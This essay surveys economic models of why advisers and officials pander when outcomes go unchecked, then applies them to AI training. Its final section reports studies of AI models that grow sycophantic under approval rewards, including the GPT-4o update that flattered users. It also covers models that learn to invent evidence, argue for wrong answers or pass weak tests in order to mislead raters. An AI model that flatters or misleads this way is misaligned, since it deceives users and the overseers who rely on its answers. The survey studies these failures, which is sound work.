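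In Devdariani's model, voters judge an official by how well off they are and can't separate the effect of his policy from that of a shock he foresaw. A very large shock decides the election whatever he does, and a very small one leaves the policy's effect easy to see, so in both cases he follows his evidence. He panders when the shock is medium-sized, because the popular policy is his only chance of reelection if the shock is bad and protects him against a mistake if it is good.

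### Options that nobody tries

An analyst who advises against funding a start-up may never have that advice checked, because nobody can observe what an unfunded company would have achieved with the money. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives two similar examples. A film critic can keep people away from an unknown director's film, and a journal referee can keep a paper obscure by recommending rejection.

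In Camara's model, the quality of the check depends on what the audience believes after hearing the report. The more confident people are in the product, the more of them try it and the more everyone learns. In the simplest version, everyone learns the truth if confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise nobody learns anything.

Suppose investors give a start-up a 40 per cent chance of success and will fund it if they think the chance is at least 25 per cent. An analyst whose signals are right 70 per cent of the time gets a favourable one, so she now thinks the company has a 61 per cent chance of success. If she says "invest", there is a 61 per cent chance that the outcome will prove her right. If she says "don't invest", investors who trust her lower their estimate to 22 per cent and keep their money. They never find out whether the company would have succeeded, and go on thinking it 78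 per cent likely that she was right. She therefore advises against investing, even though she thinks the company would probably succeed.

An expert who can't avoid the check can be honest about any company whose initial chance of success is between 30 and 70 per cent. If she can avoid it, the lower limit rises to about 44 per cent. Camara calls this a barrier to entry, because an expert can't credibly recommend the unfamiliar products that most need a recommendation.

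A better reputation can make this worse, which Camara calls the guru effect. If her signals were right only 65 per cent of the time, "don't invest" would lower investors' estimate to 26 per cent, just above the cut-off. Enough of them would still invest to reveal the truth, so she could not avoid being checked, and since she would be 55 per cent sure of success, she would say "invest". Her greater reliability therefore keeps her from being honest about this company.

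A second analyst may make it possible again to check advice against the outcome. If two analysts who are each right 70 per cent of the time disagree, their reports cancel out, investors return to their original estimate of 40 per cent, and the company gets its money. But two bad reviews may prevent the check where one would not have, and competition then makes honesty harder.

A client can also try an option and give up before the result is clear. In Liu and Sanyal's model, for example, a government may cancel a reform after an early progress report. Suppose the reform is as likely to succeed as to fail, half of all experts always know which, and the rest, the weak experts, are right 60 per cent of the time. With no progress report, a weak expert hides a third of his favourable signals, because his advice can't be checked if he recommends the status quo. Suppose instead that there is a progress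 report, which is always bad if the reform would fail and good 80 per cent of the time if it would succeed. If the government cancels after bad news, a weak expert who was wrong can hope that people will blame the report, so he hides only about 12 per cent of his favourable signals.

The expert's greater honesty may leave the government worse off. Suppose a successful reform is worth $100 million, a completed failure costs $110 million, and starting costs $55 million either way. With no progress report, the government gains $4.75 million on average each time it consults an expert. The progress report would raise this to about $5.1 million if experts didn't change their behaviour, but because they do, the gain falls slightly, to $4.7 million. A reform that a weak expert recommends has only a 48 per cent chance of being sound and also surviving the progress report, so it brings in $48 million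 on average, less than the $55 million it costs to start. Liu and Sanyal suggest that the government could commit itself by publicly handing the decision to somebody with different preferences.

### Advice that changes the result

If a forecaster warns of pile-ups and the city closes the interstate in response, the pile-ups may never happen, and her warning can look mistaken even though it was correct. When a famous analyst predicts that a bank will fail, the prediction may start the run that ruins it, so the analyst can look right without having good evidence.

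One response is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that the bank will fail with government support and the chance without it. Only one of the two situations will occur, so the forecast for the other can't be tested, and the adviser can exploit this. Suppose a client picks whichever of two projects has the better forecast, then grades the adviser by the Brier score on that project alone. The adviser believes that project A has a 70 per cent chance of success and project B has 5 per cent. If she says so, the client picks A and her expected penalty is 0.21. If she claims that A has no chance, the client picks B, which she is almost sure will fail, and her expected penalty is about 0.05. She therefore gets a better expected score by steering the client toward the worse project.

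The client can remove this incentive by sometimes ignoring the forecasts. Suppose it chooses at random, with a nine in ten chance of picking the project with the better forecast and a one in ten chance of picking the other. It then multiplies the forecaster's penalty by 10/9 if it picks the first project and by 10 if it picks the second. Each forecast then carries the same expected weight whatever she says, so she does best by being honest. A city could introduce bus routes this way, but few patients would accept a one in ten chance of getting the operation with the worse forecast.

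### Questions with no outcome

No outcome could show whether a country was right to allow assisted dying, but an audience can check what an adviser said about how many people would ask for it and how often doctors would break the rules. An adviser who fears such a check can present a factual claim as a matter of principle. Checks can't discourage pandering on questions that really are about values. Newspapers' election endorsements, which tend to match their readers' votes, may be an example of such pandering.

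### Officials who face re-election

Politicians face late results, noisy results and untried alternatives all at once. In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of how this affects politicians' decisions. In the model, voters think the popular policy is probably right, but the incumbent has better evidence. Voters want to re-elect him if he seems a better judge of policy than his challenger, and they may or may not learn how his policy turned out before they vote.

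In the merger case, voters are 60 per cent confident in the popular policy, 30 per cent of incumbents always know which policy is right, and the rest have signals that are right 70 per cent of the time. An incumbent's reputation is the probability, in voters' eyes, that he always knows. If voters expect honesty, his reputation is 32.3 per cent when he chooses the popular policy and 27.1 per cent when he chooses the unpopular one. That choice decides the election against a challenger with a reputation of 30 per cent. A challenger at 20 per cent would lose and one at 35 per cent would win whichever policy the incumbent chose, so if voters are going to learn nothing more, he has no reason to pander in either case.

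Consider an ordinary incumbent in the close race whose evidence makes him 61 per cent sure that the unpopular policy is right. Devdariani and Hirsch (2022), in *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability*, use a version of the model in which he gets 1 point for each correct policy he chooses in office. If he counts the next term at 90 per cent of this one, re-election is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63 points. Pandering costs him 0.61 − 0.39, or 0.22 points, this term. With no chance of a check, he panders. If voters learn the result with probability μ, he is honest when

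0.22 + 0.63 × [0.61μ − 0.39μ − (1 − μ)] ≥ 0

which requires μ to be at least 54 per cent. An analyst who shares her clients' prior needs only 38 per cent, even though she doesn't care whether the merger succeeds. The incumbent is harder to keep honest because the election turns a small difference in reputation into keeping or losing his job.

Shotts explains in Chipman (2016), *Political Machinations*, that newly elected leaders have less reason to pander because voters still have time to see good results. As the election approaches, the results of a new policy will probably come too late. Snyder (2011) describes one of the original paper's examples, the California governor Earl Warren, who in 1950 opposed making University of California faculty swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, in a difficult re-election campaign, he championed an oath for all state employees, though his later writings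 show that he thought it contrary to the spirit of the First Amendment and unlikely to work. The Korean War had begun in between, so the election was not the only change.

Making a check more likely only for unpopular policies can also produce policies that are both unpopular and wrong. Suppose an incumbent is so far behind that only a visible success can save him. His evidence makes him 78 per cent sure that the popular policy is right, but voters will learn its result only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the unpopular policy. The popular policy gives him about an 8 per cent chance of re-election (0.1 × 0.78), and the unpopular one gives him 13 per cent (0.6 × 0.22). If he cares only about winning, he gambles on a policy that he and the voters both think is wrong. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this "fake leadership". An incumbent who cared about policy as much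 as the one in the close race would take this gamble only if his evidence were much weaker, barely better than a coin toss.

Unreliable checks can increase pandering. Snyder also describes a 2010 paper in which Scott Ashworth and Shotts add unbiased news media that sometimes make mistakes. Voters in that model re-elect an incumbent who chose the popular policy unless the media show that he was wrong, but they re-elect one who chose the unpopular policy only if the media show that he was right. An incumbent may then pander more than he would without the media, because he fears they will mistakenly criticise a good but unpopular policy. Media that criticise him only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes make him more honest, because he has less reason to fear mistaken criticism.

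### Voters who choose what to check

In Devdariani and Hirsch's model, voters decide, after seeing the policy, whether to spend time finding out how it turned out. They do this only if the answer might change their vote, so they pay most attention in close races. Their attention also depends on the policy. With the numbers above and honest incumbents, popular policies fail 15 per cent of the time and unpopular ones 29 per cent. Voters who intend to keep the incumbent would change their minds only if the policy failed, so they have more reason to check an unpopular one, while those who intend to replace him would change theirs only if it succeeded, so they have more reason to check a popular one.

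When checking takes little effort, voters check everything and the incumbent is honest, but when it takes a great deal, they check nothing and the original model applies. Between these extremes, their attention can make matters worse than if they could learn nothing. Suppose an incumbent is comfortably ahead and voters will check only an unpopular policy. The popular policy then guarantees his re-election, while the unpopular policy he believes in gives him a 61 per cent chance. Pandering therefore gains him 0.39 × 0.63, or 0.25 points, and loses him 0.22. He panders, although he would have been honest if voters never checked. An incumbent who is behind may pander for the opposite reason, because the popular policy attracts the attention he needs.

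Selective attention can also help, because an incumbent who would otherwise lose the election for choosing an unpopular policy has more reason to choose it if voters are likely to find out that it worked. Selective attention never produces fake leadership in this model, since incumbents who want attention get it by choosing the popular policy. But a programme that makes information about government performance easier to get could hurt voters if it leads them to check only unpopular policies.

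The argument treats the electorate as one person. Real voters have almost no chance of deciding an election, so they have little reason to do this research, as Devdariani and Hirsch acknowledge.

Real people may also pander less than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, Woon (2014) ran a laboratory game in which voters saw policies but never their results, and were unsure of politicians' motives rather than their ability. In theory, every politician should have chosen the popular policy. Voters were more likely to re-elect politicians who chose it, though they also tended to favour incumbents in general. Yet most participants who played politicians chose the policy they preferred, even though it earned them less. Woon notes that, unlike real politicians, these participants had not reached their position by winning elections.

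### Seeing the result without the decision

The voters in these models always see which policy the official chose. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that voters may be better off seeing only the policy's consequences.

In one of Prat's examples, a fund manager can buy a company's shares or bet against them, and the company is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Half of all managers are good, which means they always recognise a sound company but do no better than a coin toss with an unsound one. Bad managers do no better than a coin toss with either kind. The table gives the probability that a manager is good if managers follow their signals and the investor sees both the decision and the result.

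| Manager's decision | Company proves sound | Company proves unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 67% | 50% |
| Bet against | 0% | 50% |

Buying never leaves the manager with a worse reputation and sometimes leaves them with a better one. So every manager buys, whatever the signal, and is right half the time. If the investor sees only whether the fund made money, a success raises the manager's reputation to 60 per cent and a failure lowers it to 33 per cent. The manager then does best by following the signal, which is right five times in eight. The investor makes more money and learns something about the manager.

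This remedy suits people who make decisions for others better than it suits advisers, because a client has to hear advice to use it. Even a fund manager's decision is hard to hide, because an investor who knows how the company did can work it out from the fund's return.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that information about consequences, which Prat treats as helpful, can do harm when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a flood has a 30 per cent chance of happening, an unnecessary evacuation costs $1 million, and a flood without an evacuation costs $10 million. The town should evacuate, but an official whose reputation depends on being right would do better to leave everyone at home, because there is a 70 per cent chance of no flood.

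### Early indicators and random samples

When the final result is years away, the audience can judge the adviser by an earlier indicator, such as a school reform's effect on first-year test scores. An indicator that is equally likely to be wrong in either direction weakens the incentive to be honest without reversing it. Suppose an adviser is 61 per cent sure that the reform will fail, and the indicator matches the final result 80 per cent of the time. By her estimate, there is a 57 per cent chance that the indicator will point to failure, so she still does better by predicting failure.

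Indicators that often look good even when a policy is failing are more dangerous. Suppose test scores rise in the first year after 95 per cent of reforms that eventually succeed and after half of those that eventually fail. The same adviser then puts the chance of a rise at 68 per cent, so she predicts success for a reform that she thinks will fail. A share price can mislead in the same way, which is why Brandenburger and Polak's managers conform to the market's opinion.

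Some questions can be answered only by spending money, as when a laboratory repeats an experiment or an auditor reopens a file. If each answer costs $5,000, checking 1,000 reports would cost $5 million, but checking a random 20 would cost $100,000. A client who pays by a proper scoring rule can multiply the payment for each checked report by 50, which leaves the adviser's expected reward the same as if the client checked everything. The client has to draw the sample after the advisers have reported, because advisers who knew which reports would be checked could be honest only in those.

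A sample this small gives advisers a reason to be honest, but it can't show who is good, because 20 results are too few to distinguish an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time from one who is right 60 per cent. The incentive also works only if the client has promised the payments in advance. If advisers care only about the client's opinion of them, the client may have to check a quarter of the reports or more, as in the merger case. The client must also choose which reports to check at random. In Devdariani and Hirsch's model, voters check what might change their minds, which lets incumbents avoid or attract a check.

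### Judging the reasoning

When an audience has no outcome to check, it can judge how the adviser reached her answer. Psychologists call this process accountability, and contrast it with outcome accountability, which considers only the result. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) discuss the choice between the two for intelligence agencies, which faced angry demands for accountability after they failed to predict the September 11, 2001 attacks.

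Many psychologists have favoured judging the process, partly because laboratory studies suggested that people who have to answer for results become anxious and think less carefully. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which participants made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability consistently improved their judgements in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to more complex ones.

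Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test during the final year of the IARPA forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters could predict up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Those who answered for their process had to apply a set of guidelines, such as asking how often similar things had happened before. Those who answered for their results received the same guidelines, but the researchers judged them only on accuracy.

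Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who weren't. Accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more than accountability for process did, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability made forecasters better at sharing what they knew, so people who read their explanations became more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

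The tournament did not test pandering, because nobody in it wanted to hear a particular answer. It compared the two systems on questions that were all answered within months, whereas process accountability is most useful where there is no answer. When the audience has firm opinions, an adviser may find it easier to please a reviewer than to predict an event, as the death penalty experiment suggests. Chang and colleagues also expected people held accountable for their process to fall back on standard practice, which gives them an excuse if things go wrong.

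A reviewer who sees the data and the method but not the conclusion can't reward the adviser for agreeing with them. Hiding the conclusion is easier in a statistical study than in a political argument, where the reasoning usually reveals it.

### Scoring people against each other

The remaining substitute is to ask several advisers the same question and pay them according to how their answers compare. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction. It needs no outcome, but it can reward agreement more than truth.

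Suppose a client asks two analysts whether mergers will go through and pays them $100 each whenever their answers match. Everyone thinks each merger is 90 per cent likely to go through, and each analyst has her own signal, which is right 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who gets a "no" signal still thinks the deal is 79 per cent likely to go through, so she expects an honest colleague to say "yes" 62 per cent of the time. She therefore earns $62 on average by saying "yes" and $38 by reporting her signal.

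Designers try to correct this by paying more for matches on the rarer answer. Signals for these mergers are "yes" 66 per cent of the time, so the client might pay each analyst $34 when both say "yes" and $66 when both say "no". If an analyst with a "no" signal expects her colleague to be honest, she now earns about $25 by saying "no" and $21 by saying "yes". This makes honesty an equilibrium, but it pays less than always giving the same answer. Two honest analysts earn about $24 each per merger. They would earn $34 each by always saying "yes" and $66 each by always saying "no", and either way the client would get no information.

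A more careful design rewards matches on the same merger and subtracts matches between answers about different mergers, so analysts who always give the same answer earn nothing. With a scale of $100, honest analysts earn about $3 on average, because they agree 58 per cent of the time on the same merger and 55 per cent of the time on different ones. They could earn far more by both basing their answers on something else they can see, such as whether the client sounded hopeful about the deal. If the client is hopeful about half of its deals, they will always agree about the same merger and agree about different ones half the time, which earns them $50 each. To make that convention risky, the client has to check some of the answers against what happened.

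## What changes when AI systems are rewarded for verified outcomes

Unlike most audiences judging an adviser, an AI developer can commit to a fixed formula, because training software applies whatever reward rule the developer wrote. The rule can reward answers that people like (an approval reward) or answers that pass a check against a fact, a test or a later event (a verified reward).

### How training on approval works

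A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes the base model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

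For an approval reward, the scores come from people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. People can't read millions of answers, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual version, it gives each answer y a number r(y) such that

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly.

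This procedure doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right. Suppose a rater is 80 per cent sure that a merger will go through and reads two answers that look equally competent, one predicting that it will and the other that it won't. The rater remains 80 per cent sure and so prefers the answer they already agreed with, even if they care only about accuracy. Raters who can't check the substance of an answer also tend to judge it by how it reads. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

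A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of training in which the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

(its probability under the base model) × e^(β r(y))

where β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose that a base model endorses a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time and that raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 60 per cent of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, training raises the rate of endorsement to 27 per cent, and with β = 5, to 65 per cent. If raters preferred the correction 60 per cent of the time instead, the stronger training would cut endorsement to 3 per cent.

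Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the problem worse. In this example, the developer would subtract 0.41 from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim. But to apply the penalty, the software needs a way to check which claims are false.

### Where the comparison with an adviser holds

A rater who can't check an answer is like a client who judges the merger analyst before the deal closes, so training a model on the rater's approval pushes it toward what the rater already believes. The economic models were about people, so applying them to AI is an inference, and the parallel is incomplete.

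Training makes a model produce more answers like those that earned rewards, even if it has no desire for a reputation, and the habit remains when nobody is rating it. An analyst has a reason to change as soon as she hears that her clients will start checking her calls, but a trained model whose users start checking its answers stays the same until the developer uses the results in training.

A model may also pander more than an analyst does. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's paper, clients know that ordinary analysts pander, so they give less credit for a welcome answer, and this limits how often an analyst gains by giving one. But unless the developer collects new ratings, a fixed reward model gives an agreeable answer the same score no matter how often the trained model agrees.

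The most important difference is that an AI developer can write full credit for correct answers into the reward rule before training starts, while Morris's investor can't credibly promise a broker full credit for a correct "buy". Morris's problem would return if the developer used raters who suspected the model of bias, because they might mark down a true answer that a biased system would also give.

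### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure from rewarding a model for approval is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began to restore the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

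The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

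The episode does show how a second round of approval can miss the errors of the first. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. Those users were judging the answers in much the same way as the people whose clicks had trained the model, before they could know whether the advice was any good.

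### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary approval training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small models, now several generations old, on two tasks with known answers. The models had to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. For the questions, the rewards came from reward models built from human judgements. For the programs, the researchers had too few judgements to build a reward model, so they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

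People then judged 250 answers from each model before and after training, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely improved. When both versions of a model were wrong, people approved the trained one far more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
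|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The trained models invented better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests a person would think to write. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier.

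Wen and colleagues then rewarded models for actual correctness instead of approval, in what is still one of the most direct comparisons of the two rewards. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people were misled much less often than after approval training. On the reading task, the reward covered only the answer, so the arguments became unconvincing and raters often chose "not sure". Users may therefore prefer a persuasive model to an accurate one.

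*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The researchers call this an outcome-only reward, but it did not depend on whether the models' claims were true. The models became both better behaved and more persuasive when the researchers added guidance on strategy, used a better starting model and included qualities such as honesty in the reward.

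### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Human ratings don't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's wrong belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, endorsement became more common when the highest-scoring answer was picked from a larger set. On the rest, it became rarer, as the theory predicts.

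Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded 41,783 exchanges from three public datasets of human ratings for how far each answer validated what the user had said. Raters had chosen between two answers, which were often equally validating. When the answers differed, raters chose the more validating one about 59 per cent of the time in two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

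The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Raters on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, then favoured the more validating answer by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less validating one. So the choice of raters and the instructions they receive may matter as much as any general human taste for flattery. But even a 59 per cent preference is close to the 60 per cent in the example above, which led to a large effect under hard optimisation.

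Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to pander. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a model judge favour agreement. They trained a small model with scoring instructions that either stressed or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions stressed the value than when they suppressed it.

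### How a verified reward works

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes several solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. One common method then compares each score with the average for that problem. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

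The software checks code by running it on a set of tests. Wen and colleagues' benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem. When they rewarded true correctness for comparison, a program earned the reward only if it passed every test, however elegant it looked.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case, because the check covers every step. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the model writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that their sum is 2(m + n). If someone asks it to prove the false claim that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, the checker will reject every attempt. Proofs in ordinary prose don't go through this check, and Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy in mathematical proofs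 can produce confident but incorrect responses.

All three rewards meet the four conditions for checking an outcome, and the reader's prior belief does not affect the score. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat any bias toward agreement in a verified reward as the developer's mistake in specifying the check, whereas in an approval reward it may accurately reflect what raters like. Such mistakes do happen, and models can exploit weak tests. Many questions also have no check.

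### Raters who see the consequences

A developer can also keep human-style ratings but delay them until the rater knows what the advice led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. In one version of the training, the rater judged the conversation immediately, while in the other the rater first learned how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

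In training, a larger language model simulated the customers and their purchases and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task. A simulated outcome can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that this does little harm to honesty as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

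The researchers then let 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
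| Customer's rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers couldn't tell the two assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. That is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings for this kind of advice. The assistant trained on those ratings had learned to claim features the products lacked, and its customers would have been better off on average buying nothing.

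The study has important limits. The researchers told shoppers what to look for and had them choose from a short menu of questions with prepared replies. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating, so an assistant that talked people out of good purchases could have kept its high ratings.

Hindsight training also slightly reduced sycophancy on a separate benchmark unrelated to shopping. The original model scored 0.685 (lower is better), compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. The scores fall in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are much smaller than in the shopping results.

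### Training on forecasts that have resolved

A developer can replace the simulation with real events by training a model on questions whose answers are now known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The model read about a possible event and gave a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score, so an honest forecast received the highest reward on average. When the model gave no usable number, one version of the reward applied the maximum penalty of 1, as if the model had been certain and wrong, and the other applied 0.25, the penalty a forecast of 50 per cent always receives.

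According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), one model matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from training with rewards for verified outcomes at 5 to 10 per cent. A model that started at 0.20 would finish between 0.18 and 0.19.

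The same work warns that forecasts can drift toward 0 or 100 per cent after many passes through the training questions. A proper score favours intermediate forecasts only while the model is unsure of the answer, and a model that has seen the same question several times can learn how it turned out. Xu et al. raise the related concern that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises what happened. If a 20 per cent event occurs, the reward favours whichever attempt was most confident of it, however poor the argument, and this averages out only over a large number of questions.

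Using questions about events that haven't happened yet avoids part of the problem, because the answers can't be in the model's original training data. In *FutureWorld* (2026), models search for evidence on such questions, make forecasts and receive their rewards once the outcomes are known. The researchers trained a model for eight consecutive days, saved a copy each day and tested every copy on the same 500 questions. They report gains over the eight days.

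The choice of scoring rule also makes some difference. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with five proper scores, keeping the rest of the training the same. The questions came from news events 7 to 90 days ahead. Most copies improved on the untrained model. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at telling events that happened from those that didn't, while the copy trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

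These experiments come closest to applying the economists' remedy to AI, but they measure forecasting skill, not pandering. The results don't show whether the trained models' forecasts would change if users said which outcome they hoped for.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages bluffing. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gets 0.3 on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Backus and Little's scientists face the same incentive when the regulator checks only whether their answer was right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that this reward measures accuracy but is not a proper scoring rule, so we should expect models trained on it to be overconfident.

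*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes that the model state its confidence q along with its answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The model's expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p), or p². If p is 30 per cent, stating that confidence yields 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty yields 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

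The first term, the reward for correctness, is needed because with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, that strategy scores 0 and an honest attempt scores more on average. Questions about whether a given event will happen don't have this problem, since the forecaster can't choose the event.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* compared this reward with the ordinary right-or-wrong one. The ordinary reward made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a similar advantage in forecasting. Its model, which had 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 50,000 questions that required a written answer, such as a name, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On the questions with written answers, rewarding both accuracy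 and the Brier score gave better accuracy than rewarding the Brier score alone, with an equally good Brier score. With the combined reward, the model answered "unknown" only about 4 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed with low stated confidence. Readers could therefore see how little to rely on the guess, which they could not do with a bluff.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a variant for cases in which the developer sees only the result of the option the model chose. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of c − p, where p is the probability it gave to that option. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as training on the full Brier score would, even without results for the other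 options.

### Sycophancy before and after verified rewards

If verified rewards cure pandering, sycophancy should fall when a developer adds them. Two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, allow a rough check because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Preference training comes after fine-tuning, and verified rewards come last. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of every copy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third covers social behaviour, such as validating users and avoiding direct advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

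| Model and test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After verified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, abandons correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3, sides with opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3, social | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, abandons correct answers | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, sides with opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
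| Tülu 3, social | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Verified rewards clearly didn't reduce sycophancy here. In five of the six rows, the last figure is close to the one before it. In the sixth, OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, it is almost 12 points higher. In theory, verified rewards should help least with opinions, because no check can settle them. The rise may also come partly from the test, which discards answers that take no clear side, so training that rewards definite answers could change which replies count.

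*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also followed OLMo 3 through its training stages. The study used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 gave in 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 per cent after preference training, and the rate stayed about the same through the verified-rewards stage. In Tülu 3, preference training slightly lowered the rate. The two studies' results therefore differ on how much preference training matters in OLMo 3, but verified rewards did not undo the earlier damage in either study.

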